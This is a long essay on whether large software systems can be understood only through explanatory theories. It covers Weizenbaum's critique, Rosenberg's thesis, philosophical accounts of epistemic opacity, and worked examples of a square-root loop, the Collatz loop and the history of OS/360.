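# Whether large software systems are comprehensible only through explanatory theories

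## Where the question comes from

A large software system is a program, or a set of programs that work together, too big for one person to write. Banks, airlines, armies and tax offices run on such systems, and many people add to them over many years. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can understand such a system as a whole. Some think it is too big to understand. Others think the problem is how people build large programs, and that people can understand a program of any size if it is based on a good theory.

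Source code is the text of a program. Programmers write it as instructions in an artificial language, and other software translates these into operations for the machine. A patch is a small change to source code, made to repair a fault or add a function. An operating system, such as Windows or Linux, is the program that manages the computer and divides its memory and processor time among the other programs, which all depend on it.

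A neural network is a different kind of program. Its programmers write fairly short code that multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, called parameters, which determine nearly everything about how the network behaves. An automatic process called training sets the parameters. In a common form of training, software runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. A person who reads through the resulting numbers learns almost nothing from them.

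### Weizenbaum's article of 1972

The question in its present form goes back to Joseph Weizenbaum's *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, published in *Science* in 1972. Weizenbaum was a computer science professor at MIT, known to the public, if at all, for ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist in conversation. He also had experience with commercial software, having belonged to the General Electric team that developed the first computer system for deposit accounts at the Bank of America, according to the biographical note in *Computers and People* (1976), a magazine that reprinted part of his later book.

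Most of the article concerns how computers affect people's picture of themselves. The argument about comprehensibility fills only a few paragraphs and relies on a distinction Weizenbaum draws earlier between a working program and a theory. He illustrates it with bicycle riding. A physicist can write down differential equations that any rider must satisfy. An engineer can instead build a riding machine from rules of thumb, such as moving the weight to the left in response to a displacement to the left. The machine may ride perfectly well even if its builder can't explain why those rules suffice. Weizenbaum grants that theory and tinkering can help each other, as aerodynamics and aircraft design did early in the twentieth century. But he considers a working program only a description that runs, and he wants people to judge it by the theory behind it.

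He then names two programs that pass this test. He writes that Dendral, a Stanford chemistry program, "commands more chemistry than do many Ph.D. chemists". Mathlab does applied mathematics; his footnote for it cites a paper on Macsyma, the MIT program for algebra and calculus. The knowledge in both programs came from explicit theories, so people can evaluate it by evaluating the theories. A user who thinks Mathlab has returned a wrong integral can check a textbook. Apart from possible errors in the program, Weizenbaum says, the user's quarrel is with a specific mathematical theory, not with the machine or its programmer.

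That exception for program errors is large. Calculus determines what an integral should be, but it doesn't help anyone find the line of source code that produced a wrong one. So Weizenbaum's argument supports the claim that outsiders can criticise Mathlab's answers, but not the stronger claim that anyone understands how it works.

Weizenbaum contrasts these two programs with the ones that managers, governments and armed forces rely on, which he calls "enormous patchworks of programming techniques strung together to make them work". He has in mind the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the Pentagon's war games. Here, "patchwork system" means any program that grew by local repairs and additions and has no general theory of the whole. A patchwork may well contain pieces of theory. Weizenbaum says that builders quickly take over techniques from programs like Dendral, and that their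 patchworks then "work" better (the quotation marks are his). But adding a sound routine to a patchwork doesn't give anyone a theory of the whole.

In his account, teams of programmers build these systems, often over many years, and most of the original programmers have left or turned to other work by the time anyone uses the result. At that point, no single person or small team can understand the inner workings any longer. He was not the first to raise such concerns. He quotes a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that human criticism of a machine may come too late to matter, and Marvin Minsky's *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas* (1967) had already attacked the belief that computers can do only what people program them to do.

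The evidence in the article is thin. Weizenbaum cites no study of any military system, and secrecy would have kept most readers from checking. He gives a reference for only one accident, in which a programming error destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons at once on 11 September 1971, while a satellite was monitoring their instruments. The accident shows how much damage a mistake can do, but it isn't an example of a program that nobody could understand, since somebody evidently traced the loss to the error.

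### Unknown rules and frozen systems

Weizenbaum draws two consequences from the loss of understanding. One is that decisions come to follow rules and criteria that no one knows explicitly. The source code contains every rule, but it can be too long and tangled for any reader to work out what the rules jointly imply. Someone who wants to know why such a system picked one village as a target and not the next then has no practical way to find out, even though the answer is in the code.

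The other consequence is that the system becomes immune to change. A programmer who alters it substantially without understanding the rest in detail will very probably stop the whole system from working, so people learn to leave it alone. Weizenbaum thinks many existing systems are already this complex, including some operating systems and some compilers (programs that translate source code for the machine). He says no one likes the operating systems of certain large computers, but no one can substantially change them or get rid of them because too many people depend on them.

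The example mixes two reasons a system can be hard to change. Nobody can foresee what a change will break, and thousands of users have arranged their work around the system as it stands. The second reason would apply even if some engineer understood every line, much as a country finds it hard to switch the side of the road on which people drive. So an operating system's resistance to reform is weak evidence that nobody understands it. Weizenbaum's later remark that such systems are unmodifiable "except in that they can grow" supports his case better, because we would expect that pattern from ignorance in particular. A programmer who cannot list all the uses of an old piece of code is safer adding a new piece beside it than altering it, and each addition leaves the next programmer with more to learn.

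Weizenbaum is most troubled by the effect on responsibility. He thinks policy makers who rely on computer systems they do not understand have distanced themselves from their own decisions, much like a bomber pilot who never sees the village he burns. He compares the machine's output with scripture. His father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could then read the text, imagine a human author, infer that author's values and agree or disagree. He says the systems in the Pentagon have, in a very real sense, no authors. Perhaps hundreds of programmers worked on them, but the whole does not express the intention of any person or group, so a critic has no theory or author to argue with.

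With this comparison, Weizenbaum may have conceded more than he intended. He could argue with scripture, even though it is not a theory in the way that calculus is, because he could reconstruct what its writers were trying to do. If so, a patchwork program might also be open to criticism without a theory, provided its makers were still around to explain it. The programmers' departure would then contribute as much to the problem as the way they had worked.

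### The 1975 essay and the 1976 book

Three years later Weizenbaum (1975) returned to the subject in the magazine *Partisan Review* to explain how a patchwork comes about. He describes the compulsive programmer, or hacker, who in his view has technique but no knowledge, and so has nothing to form theories about. People can build programming systems without a plan, he says, just as they can build houses, cities and national economic policies without one, but such a system becomes less stable as it grows. When a part fails unexpectedly, the hacker repairs it so that the visible trouble goes away. Without a general theory of the whole, however, the result can only be a more or less chaotic collection of parts, and people discover how these affect one another "only piecemeal and by experiment". The hacker then alternates between adding new features and trying to explain why the old ones misbehave.

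Suppose a pension office finds that its program pays some people a month early, and a programmer adds a line that shifts their starting date. The payments now go out on time. But years before, another programmer had noticed the same wrong date in the tax calculation and had added a correction there, which now changes a date that is already right. Each programmer could defend his own line, and only someone who knew what the date was supposed to mean throughout the program would have foreseen the conflict.

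In his 1972 *Science* article, Weizenbaum wrote of a threshold of complexity, as if size alone did the harm. He is more careful in the 1975 extract, where he writes that systems built without a plan become unstable as they grow. He is also fairer to the hackers than his tone suggests. He admits that without their work, few of the sophisticated time-sharing systems, language translators and graphics systems of the day would exist, which is a difficulty for the view that work without a theory leads nowhere.

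Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* appeared in 1976. He says in the preface that his main arguments are that man and machine differ and that people ought not to give some tasks to computers, whether or not computers can do them. A chapter near the end discusses incomprehensible programs. Bruce Buchanan (1976), in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, says the chapter's main point is that computer programs are not easily understood.

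Earlier in the book, Weizenbaum writes that to understand something is always to understand it at a certain level. Natalie, a granddaughter of his who writes about programming, quotes the passage at length on her blog. An actuary, he says, uses mathematical tools whose foundations he almost certainly does not understand, and people do not need the axioms of arithmetic to make change. He also says that programmers do not need to have the theory before they start work, because people program, as they write, in order to come to understand. So Weizenbaum cannot fairly be read as demanding that somebody know every line of a large system. On this account, a patchwork fails because nobody understands the whole of it at any level.

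### Replies from people who built programs

The best-known quarrel over the book began when John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, reviewed it harshly. Weizenbaum (1976) answered him point by point in *A Response to John McCarthy*. The five "main points" that McCarthy had found in the book concern subjects such as the reasoning power of computers and the standing of science as a source of knowledge, but not comprehensibility.

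Two other Stanford reviewers did take it up, and both had worked on Dendral, which Weizenbaum had cited as a good example. Buchanan conceded the chapter's main point and called it a great shortcoming of programs, though one his colleagues had noticed. His remedy differed from Weizenbaum's. He wrote that a program becomes less dangerous if it can show its line of reasoning from problem to solution and if users can query its assumptions and methods. A competent manager would examine the basis for the program's decisions and stay willing to override them. This proposal concerns single decisions and does not obviously require a general theory of the program, but the user must be able to tell good reasoning from bad in the program's field. In chemistry the user has a theory to judge by, while it is harder to say what a user would rely on in judging the choice of bombing targets.

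Joshua Lederberg (1976), a geneticist, agreed that the successes in chemistry and mathematics rested on "strong theories" of their subject matter, and that building a working model does not by itself explain anything. But he thought some problems may be too complex for programs that people write out in detail, so researchers should let programs grow from a human design and develop by a dynamic of their own. People might then have substantial power to solve problems without "understanding" them, a conclusion Weizenbaum would have hated. Lederberg added that people should not trust such a program merely because its designers were clever, since it would be another experiment, "to be validated only by experience". He also complained that Weizenbaum offers no objective criterion for telling true understanding from its absence. This complaint is fair, because the *Science* article gives examples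 of programs that people can and cannot challenge, but no test for judging a new one.

Benjamin Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, doubted that the worst case could arise. Kuipers was at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and wrote his notes after a seminar with Weizenbaum. He understood Weizenbaum to fear that hackers with no grasp of theory would produce intelligent programs from which nobody would learn anything about human beings. Kuipers thought it exceedingly unlikely that anyone could solve the very hard problems of intelligence without a deep theory. His forecast seems to have held up badly, and Lederberg's rather well. People now train neural networks that write essays and source code, though nobody had a deep theory of intelligence to build them from. One could still defend Kuipers by saying that training finds something like a theory and stores it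 in the parameters, from which researchers have yet to extract it.

### Rosenberg's thesis and the three claims

The first long study of the question seems to be Ronni Rosenberg's *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), an MIT master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised. By then the worry had reportedly spread beyond the universities. Rosenberg writes, citing only hearsay, that a vice-president of the computer maker Burroughs considered the incomprehensibility of large systems the most serious problem facing the industry.

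Rosenberg found the existing notion of incomprehensibility too loose to work with and set out to sharpen it. Her central thesis ties incomprehensibility to trust. Someone who cannot explain or trace the output of a large system can either redo the computer's work or accept the output uncritically, and the economics favour acceptance. She quotes John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, who said that a man on a salary cannot afford to spend a week doing by hand what a computer does in five minutes. So people go from relying on the system to trusting it without justification. Her view of the role of theory is close to her supervisor's but more guarded. She writes that incomprehensible systems *often* turn out to rest on no well-formed theory. She also states outright what Weizenbaum had left his readers to infer, that people can understand Macsyma, despite its extreme size and complexity,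 because the mathematics behind it is well defined and hardly anyone disputes it.

Weizenbaum and Rosenberg conflate three claims that can be true or false independently. In each, "theory" means an explanatory theory, a body of general statements from which a person can work out why a system behaves as it does and what it would do if its inputs or parts were different.

- The size claim: very large systems are necessarily incomprehensible.
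- The sufficiency claim: a good theory makes a large system comprehensible.
- The necessity claim: nothing but a theory does.

Each of these claims is general enough that one clear counterexample would refute it. A very large program that people understand would refute the size claim. A program that remained opaque despite an excellent theory would refute the sufficiency claim, and a large program that people understood by means other than a theory would refute the necessity claim. It is hard to agree on what counts as a clear case, which is again Lederberg's complaint.

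Weizenbaum relies on the sufficiency claim when he praises Dendral and Mathlab. He comes close to the necessity claim in 1975, when he says that a system without a general theory can only be a chaotic aggregate, although his remark about his father allows that a known author could serve the same purpose as a theory. He has already denied the size claim by drawing the contrast. If size alone made a program incomprehensible, a theory could not make a large one comprehensible, and it would be pointless to blame the state of the Pentagon's systems on their lack of one. A reader could object that he never says how large Dendral and Mathlab were, and that they may have been comprehensible because they were small. Rosenberg's description rules that out for Macsyma, at least.

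## What it means to understand a program and to have a theory of it

Lederberg complained that Weizenbaum gave no objective way to tell true understanding from its absence. Rosenberg takes up the problem in the second chapter of her thesis, though she does not promise a test. She opens the chapter with her supervisor's view that nobody understands anything totally and that no test of understanding is absolutely reliable. She asks anyone who calls a system incomprehensible to make the complaint precise by saying who fails to understand it, what they need it for, and by what standard they judge it.

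### Who understands, and for what purpose

Rosenberg writes that incomprehensibility is not a property of a system in the way that colour is a property of an orange. Her example is an airline's reservation system, which may be perfectly clear to the clerks who use it every day and hopelessly complex to the analysts who have to modify it. Both groups are right, because a clerk needs to know what happens to a seat when a passenger cancels, while an analyst needs to know every other part of the program that uses the record of that seat, including parts no clerk ever sees.

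"Understanding" a program covers several abilities, and people can have one without the others. Suppose an airline's booking system refuses to sell the last six seats on a Friday flight. A programmer with the logs can trace the refusal by listing the instructions that ran and the numbers they used. A clerk who has seen it before can predict it. To explain it, someone has to know that the airline holds six seats for passengers from a late connecting flight. An analyst who wants to change the rule safely must also know that the catering program uses the same seat count to decide how many meals to load. An auditor who can do none of these things may still have good grounds to trust the seat counts, because they have matched the boarding passes for ten years.

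Rosenberg treats tracing as the simplest kind of understanding and thinks it is seldom practical. She prefers a "theory of behaviour", an account of what a system does that lets people explain and check its output without reading its code. She compares it to the theories that psychologists accept as a way of understanding some aspect of human beings. A theory of behaviour is more concise than pages of annotated code, and people can use it to predict output and notice errors. If the output departs from the theory, either the output or the theory is wrong.

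Rosenberg admits that this convenience has a drawback. Users come to think of the system in terms of the theory, so they may notice a wrong output without knowing how to repair the system. Somebody has to repair the code, which may be largely incomprehensible, and if nobody can, users must give up the system or adapt to its quirks. They also need some reason to believe that the system implements the theory. Rosenberg recommends testing it on the hardest cases they can devise, but she doesn't think even thorough testing settles whether they should rely on it, because a failure rate that is tolerable in a university project may be intolerable in air traffic control.

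In the same chapter she says that people may know a system well enough to be confident of it in normal use but not well enough to risk changing it. She suggests that they should probably leave a system alone if its designers did not build it to be changed, and gives the US Social Security Administration's computer system as an example. But she concedes that such simple advice won't help much. Designers working to a deadline often put off questions of reliability until the system is in use, and by then people may need to change it anyway.

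In one of Rosenberg's cases, designers set out to computerise the Bank of America and discovered that no organised body of rules governed its work. Staff handled unusual transactions informally, many of them case by case. The designers had to write rules where none had existed, and the new system discouraged staff from making decisions to suit a particular customer. A programmer could have understood all of these rules by reading the code and still not known how they related to the work they replaced. Rosenberg calls a system functionally incomprehensible if people cannot tell how it relates to the problem they believe it solves. She therefore counts the people who design, maintain and use a system as parts of it.

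A team can understand a program even if no member understands all of it. In his 1967 essay, Minsky predicted that several programmers sharing a computer would develop the same large program, each adding rules independently and testing them on different examples. He thought the program might get better, though none of them would understand all of it. But if one programmer knows the fares, another the seats and a third the loyalty points, they can explain a wrong ticket price together, provided each can tell the others what they need to know about his part. The two programmers who patched the pension program could not have done this, because neither knew about the other's patch.

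So a fair test for a team is whether its members can, by talking to one another, answer a question about the system soon enough to be useful. A team can pass this test one year and fail it the next because two people have left, even if the program has not changed.

### Opacity and transparency

Philosophers of science came to the same problem through computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2008) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps and facts that matter to justifying the result. He allows that people differ about which ones matter. One reader of a mathematical proof may regard a step as part of the justification, while another may find it too trivial to include.

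He then defines a stronger condition, in which a process is *essentially* opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements. Much of the dispute about large software depends on this difference. If nobody at the Pentagon in 1972 understood a target selection program, it was opaque to those people at that time, but a few capable analysts might have come to understand it with two years of work. The size claim is about essential opacity, since it says that very large systems are *necessarily* incomprehensible. Evidence that the staff of some office don't understand their software doesn't establish that claim.

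Humphreys believes that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. He sees a parallel with scientific work divided among a group, where no one person understands the whole, but he thinks the opacity of computations has very different sources. In group work, some person took each step and could defend it, whereas in a simulation a machine takes most of the steps and no person ever looks at them.

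The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that a computation's speed does not prevent people from understanding it. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer happens too fast for anyone to follow, but a programmer can still understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. Length is an obstacle, because checking every step of a long computation might take more than a lifetime. Her more important objection is that someone who checked every step and found nothing wrong might still not see how the steps interact, or how much each contributed to the result.

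She also argues that tracing one output is a poor substitute for understanding a program. Some input might make a very complicated program stop at once with an error message. Anyone could follow that path from beginning to end and learn almost nothing about the rest of the program.

In place of one idea of transparency, Creel proposes three:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out. An algorithm is an abstract procedure, and programmers can write the same one as code in many ways.
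- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. It takes more than an ability to read the code, because one must understand how the code as written brings about the result.
- Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on a particular machine and with particular data.

People can lack any one of these while having another. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same model with two standard cosmology software packages. They knew what both packages were supposed to calculate, but comparing the results exposed coding errors that the field had not known about. Run transparency can be missing for telescopes carried by high-altitude balloons, where cosmic rays strike the electronics and flip single bits. A scientist could not find such a fault by studying the algorithm or the code, because neither contains it.

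Functional transparency can fail even when people wrote the whole program. Creel discusses the kludge, a local repair that makes a program work but has no theoretical justification. A climate model may seem to follow a tidy algorithm, but if it contains many kludges, it may actually carry out a different one. This is the same problem as the patchwork of the 1970s, and it explains why a clean diagram of a system can mislead people who have never examined the code.

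Some writers disagree about whether opacity is a fact about a system or about the people trying to understand it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that writers use the word for both. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from human limitations at all. A writer on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that opaque processes are not new, since people can track the inputs and outputs of many processes in their own brains but have no access to what happens in between.

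I would be a mistake to infer from Humphreys's definition that opacity is merely subjective.

Whether an analyst can safely change a program is a matter of fact, even though the answer varies between analysts. A program may be built in a way that baffles everyone equally, and then it makes little practical difference whether we blame the program or its readers. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, adds that opacity comes in degrees. That seems right, but the number of lines an analyst doesn't understand is a poor measure of opacity. An analyst who knows every line of the pension program except the one that shifts the date could still make a serious mistake when changing it.

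### Theories, descriptions and specifications

*Seeing without knowing*, a paper on algorithmic accountability, questions the common assumption that seeing a system means knowing how it works. A person can see every step of a process without knowing why the steps achieve anything. It isn't clear that Humphreys's definition covers this kind of ignorance, because why a process works is not one of its steps. An explanatory theory supplies that reason. People often confuse such a theory with other things they can have when they have a program, which are useful but are not theories.

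The most obvious candidate for a theory of a program is a description of it. Rosenberg quotes Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, who held that the source text completely defines a system. Setting aside the machine and the people, he was right, but someone who reads the whole definition may still have no idea why the system behaves as it does. Weizenbaum had this in mind when he wrote that a computer model is "a description that works".

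Weizenbaum's notion of a model is stricter than the everyday one. He says one thing models another when the same theory accounts for the same aspects of both things' behaviour. A small hull in a water tank models a ship because the same equations of drag apply to both. A program that merely produces similar behaviour doesn't qualify. Weizenbaum was writing about a program that imitated a paranoid patient, and he remarked, in terms few would use today, that a typewriter mirrors the behaviour of an autistic child, since one types a question and gets no response. That resemblance doesn't teach anyone anything about autism.

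A lookup table is the extreme case of prediction without understanding. Suppose a program accepts any whole number from one to a million and returns its square root to four decimal places, and somebody runs it on every number and prints the results. The owner of this table can predict every output, but he can't say why the root of 2 is 1.4142, or what the program would return if a programmer changed one of its lines. He might notice that whenever one number is four times another, its root is twice as large. That would be the start of a theory, and the table would be good evidence for it.

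A theory has to connect the outputs in the table to something a person can reason from. A shorter version of the table isn't necessarily a theory, because ordinary compression software can shrink the table to a fraction of its size without helping anyone understand square roots.

A specification states what a program ought to do. The Source Academy's online JavaScript edition of the textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* defines the square root of x in the standard way, as the non-negative number y such that y² = x. Anyone can use this definition to check a proposed root by squaring it but, as the textbook points out, it offers almost no help in finding one. It also doesn't explain why any particular program finds a root, since a good program and a faulty one can have the same specification.

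Documentation is whatever people write about a program for other people to read. It may or may not contain a theory. One programmer might annotate a line that adds two numbers called R and S with "adds S to R", which repeats the code. Another might write "the root lies between R and S, so we take their average". A reader can use the second comment to judge whether the line is right. The example also suggests that there is no sharp boundary between description and theory, since a description at a high enough level already explains a little.

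### A loop that finds square roots

The comment about R and S fits a short program in Minsky's essay. He attributes the method to Isaac Newton, although the Source Academy traces it to Heron of Alexandria in the first century. The program takes a number X and starts with the guess R = 1. On each pass it divides X by R, averages the result with R, and makes this average the new R. It then subtracts R squared from X to get the remaining error, V. If V is more than .001 away from zero, the program makes another pass. Otherwise it stops.

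A patient reader can carry out these instructions with a pencil. The results for two values of X are:

| Pass | R when X = 2 | V | R when X = 0.00000001 | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | | 1 | |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1.4167 | −0.0069 | 0.25 | −0.0625 |
| 3 | 1.4142 | −0.000006 (stops) | 0.125 | −0.0156 |
| 4 | | | 0.0625 | −0.0039 |
| 5 | | | 0.03125 | −0.00098 (stops) |

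The program's answer for 2 is very accurate, but its answer for 0.00000001 is more than 300 times the true square root, 0.0001. Someone reading the lines individually would have no reason to expect this difference.

The theory behind the method accounts for both. R and X/R multiply to give X, so if one of them is larger than the root, the other must be smaller, and the root lies between them. How much closer the average comes is a matter of algebra. If R misses the root by R − √X, the next guess misses it by

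(R − √X)² / 2R.

This expression can't be negative when R is positive, so after the first pass the guess is never below the root. It also follows that each later pass at least halves the error, so the loop must eventually stop for every positive X if the arithmetic is exact. The error shrinks much faster close to the root because the formula squares an error that is already small. For X = 2, the error falls from 0.086 to 0.0025 and then to 0.000002.

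When R is far above the root, however, X/R is close to zero, and averaging it with R does little more than halve R, as the right-hand columns show. The program would reach the true root if it continued, but it stops on the fifth pass because the square of 0.03125 is about 0.00098, which is within .001 of X. A proof that the program always ends with V inside the tolerance would be sound, but it would not rule out this useless result, because the fault is in the choice of a fixed tolerance.

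In a similar example from the Source Academy, the root of 0.0001 comes out as about 0.0323 instead of 0.01. The suggested remedy is to make the tolerance depend on the guess, stopping when the error in the square is less than 0.0001 times R. The textbook claims only that this alleviates the problem, and the theory shows why it can't do more. The error in the square shrinks in proportion to the square of the root, while the new tolerance shrinks in proportion to the root itself, so the tolerance is still too large for small enough numbers. For X = 0.00000001, the revised program stops at about 0.000148, nearly 50% more than the true root. A tolerance of 0.0001 times X would shrink at the same rate as the error.

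Someone who has the theory can also answer questions about inputs that nobody has tried. If X is −2, for example, V is always −2 or less, because R² is never negative, so the program cannot reach its normal end. But the algebra assumes exact arithmetic, and real machines round their numbers. In the usual 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 10¹⁶ are 2 apart, so for an X of that size, V is either exactly zero or at least 2 away from it. If no rounded guess makes V exactly zero, the program runs forever. Someone who knew Newton's method but nothing about the machine would have predicted that it stops. Creel's run transparency is meant to supply this missing knowledge of the machine.

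The program has another fault, which Newton's method does not expose. In the slightly revised text of Minsky's essay that is now online, the last instruction prints V, but the root is in R. Given 2, the program therefore prints about −0.000006, where a user would expect 1.4142. Its syntax is correct and it runs without errors. The theory explains the values of V and R equally well, so it gives no reason to print one rather than the other. Only a reader who knows what the program is *for* can see the mistake. Someone else might become suspicious because the output is always within .001 of zero, but that suspicion also depends on a guess about what a user would want. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur counted such knowledge of purpose as part of the theory that a program's makers have.

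Minsky says that at each line of a program, the current state and the next step are perfectly clear. He also says that until someone has analyzed the program mathematically, we should regard it as expressing "a useful but poorly understood idea". Both remarks are correct, so a reader can follow a program completely without understanding why it works.

### A loop without a theory

For square roots, the theory exists and a reader only has to learn it. Some programs are even shorter, yet nobody has a theory of them. The best known is the Collatz loop, named after the mathematician Lothar Collatz. It takes a positive whole number and halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. It then does the same with the result, and stops if it ever reaches 1.

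Starting from 6, the numbers are 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. From 26 the program needs ten steps. From 27 it needs 111, and the numbers climb as high as 9,232. Researchers have used computers to check every starting number up to more than 10²⁰, and the program has stopped each time. But mathematicians have no accepted proof that it always will.

A slight variation of the program is easy to explain, so the difficulty doesn't come from the program's form. Suppose the program adds one to an odd number without tripling it first. An odd number n larger than 1 then becomes n + 1, which is even, and on the next step (n + 1)/2, which is smaller than n. Even numbers shrink immediately because they are halved. The value therefore keeps falling until it reaches 1. This short argument is a complete theory of why the modified program stops.

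With the tripling restored, the argument fails, because (3n + 1)/2 is larger than n. A statistical argument suggests that the numbers should still come down. Tripling is always followed by at least one halving, and if the results behaved like random even numbers, there would be two halvings on average. Multiplying by three and halving twice leaves three quarters of the original, so the numbers ought to shrink in the long run. This makes it unsurprising that so many starting numbers have reached 1, but it can't rule out an exception. The same statistical argument applies if the program *subtracts* one after tripling, but then 5 leads to 14, 7, 20, 10 and back to 5, so the program never stops.

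By most of the standards in this section, people know the Collatz loop as well as anyone could know a program. They know the algorithm, can read the code at a glance, and can trace any run that has finished. But they cannot tell, before or during a run from an untried number, whether it will finish, and they cannot explain why every run so far has. On a strict reading of Creel, the loop even lacks structural transparency if the result to be explained is that the program always reaches 1.

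This opacity may or may not be essential in Humphreys's sense. Creel mentions the halting problem in a note on the limits of prediction. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. His result does not imply that humans cannot answer the question about this particular loop, and someone may yet publish a proof.

A working programmer might object that the Collatz loop is really an unsolved problem in number theory. The objection is partly right, because programmers usually write loops that obviously end, such as one that goes through a bank's accounts and stops after the last, and the Collatz loop gives no reason to think that ordinary programs are mysterious. One could also argue that people understand the program because they know exactly what it does, and merely lack a theorem about it. Rosenberg would say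 that whether this knowledge is enough depends on what they need the program for. It is enough for someone who wants to work out the next number, but a programmer who had to guarantee that the loop always finishes could not do so, even though its code is short and every line is clear.

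## Does great size make a system incomprehensible?

Few people have defended outright the claim that great size makes a system incomprehensible. In a 1979 lecture that Rosenberg quotes, Weizenbaum rejected it and called incomprehensibility "not a necessary property of even huge computer systems". He also complained that most large systems of the time dealt only with sheer magnitude, not complexity. Anyone who understands one record in a file of ten million bank balances understands them all.

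Hardware is another case where size does little harm. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak, in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), points out that a computer has more parts than any program it runs, since it needs at least one memory location for every symbol of the program. Yet hardware seldom fails, while commercial software is full of faults. Cherniak attributes the difference to structure. The cells of a disk are nearly independent, so engineers can test a sample and infer that the rest are sound. In a program, by contrast, execution branches and each instruction may depend on what many others have done, so testing a sample reveals little about the rest.

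A defender of the size claim therefore needs to identify something that grows with a program and prevents people from understanding it, and the oldest candidate is time.

### Understanding that comes too late

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) grants that people may in principle be able to understand, sooner or later, the behaviour of any machine they can build. But this might take years or generations, and the machine may finish its task long before then. He compares the operator to the sorcerer's apprentice, who would drown if he had to search his master's library for the spell that stops the broom.

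Wiener's main example was a checkers program developed at IBM. Simple game-playing programs of the time gave fixed numerical weights to things like pieces gained and mobility, and chose the move with the highest total. A learning program also periodically reviewed past games and adjusted its weights to fit the games that had ended in wins. After ten to twenty hours of this, the checkers program could beat its programmer.

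The example concerns speed and learning much more than size, and Wiener seems to have understood the program rather well. He could explain that it played the end game clumsily because it used the same strategy throughout, although on a nearly empty board the main problem is moving into position, not direct attack. The program beat its own author, but Wiener could explain this weakness because he knew what kind of calculation it performed. He didn't have to keep pace with it during a game to understand that.

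Wiener's example of a bottle factory is similar. The owner sets the machinery for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped making bottles. Such a program need not be obscure, and the owner could have foreseen the surplus if he had thought about the instruction before switching the factory on. Wiener was right that people need to understand a machine in time to act, but they can often gain that understanding before it starts.

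Size makes a system harder to understand. Suppose an analyst can read and absorb a thousand lines of code a day, which is fast. Cherniak gives ten million lines as the upper estimate for the software of the American missile shield planned in the 1980s. Reading it all would take the analyst 10,000 working days, or about forty years, and other programmers would rewrite much of the code in the meantime. Forty analysts could finish in a year, but whether they would then understand the program depends on how much each needs to know about the parts the others have read.

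### Programs as courts

Minsky thought they would have to know a great deal, because the parts of an advanced program call on one another in ways that its author cannot list in advance. He compared such parts to courts of law. His example is a question-answering program that Bertram Raphael wrote at MIT in 1964, which had to decide whether "has" meant "owns" or "has as a part". Given the sentence "the clock has a chain", the program searched its records for chains as parts and chains as possessions. If it found only one kind of record, it chose the matching sense. If it found both, it checked its stored information about clocks, and if that was inconclusive, it asked the user to rephrase.

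The outcome depended on earlier sentences. "Dick has a chain" could be interpreted differently depending on whether the user had already typed "John owns a chain". Minsky says that in a program with many such courts, each able to consult the others, the programmer may have written all the legal principles and still have only a sketchy idea of when any one court will hear a case.

Patches make this worse, as Minsky's own example shows. Warren Teitelman's PILOT system (1966) let a programmer alter a program by typing advice to it. Teitelman used it on a program for solving the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals eat any missionaries they outnumber. He advised the program to reject a position if missionaries were on both banks and the first bank held unequal numbers of missionaries and cannibals.

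This works even though it seems too strict. Missionaries in a majority on one bank are safe there, but because the totals are equal, cannibals then have a majority on the other bank. Now suppose a colleague who has never seen the advice changes the puzzle to four missionaries and three cannibals. The program will reject a safe position with three missionaries and two cannibals on one bank and one of each on the other.

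The method was attractive because Teitelman could give his advice without knowing how the rest of the program measured progress. When a piece of advice fails, Minsky says, the programmer can either understand the whole program and really fix it, or add more advice to cover the bad case. A programmer who keeps adding advice "begins to hope instead of know".

The faulty rule, though, fits on one line, so programmers can lose their understanding in this way even in a very small program. In a larger program, whoever changes the totals is more likely not to have read the rule that depends on them. The error was also avoidable, because a rule that checked each bank for outnumbered missionaries would still have worked after the change.

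### The history of OS/360

The best-known measurements of what years of patching do to a program come from OS/360, the operating system IBM wrote in the 1960s for its System/360 computers. IBM had asked one of its researchers, Meir Lehman, to study how its programmers worked. Godfrey (2013) recounts that Lehman found them increasingly interested in their own productivity, which they measured in lines of code per day and tests passed. In *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, Lehman (1996) writes that the data from a 1968 study led him to OS/360 and, over twenty years, to eight "laws" of software evolution.

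For *A model of large program development*, Belady and Lehman had records of each release of OS/360, including its size, its date, the staff and machine time spent on it, and the number of modules (IBM's name for the separate pieces of code) that programmers had added, deleted or changed. According to *Lehman and Belady*, a short summary of their work, the total number of modules grew linearly from release to release, but the number affected by each release grew exponentially. Programmers spent less and less effort on flaws in the original design and more and more on flaws that earlier repairs had introduced.

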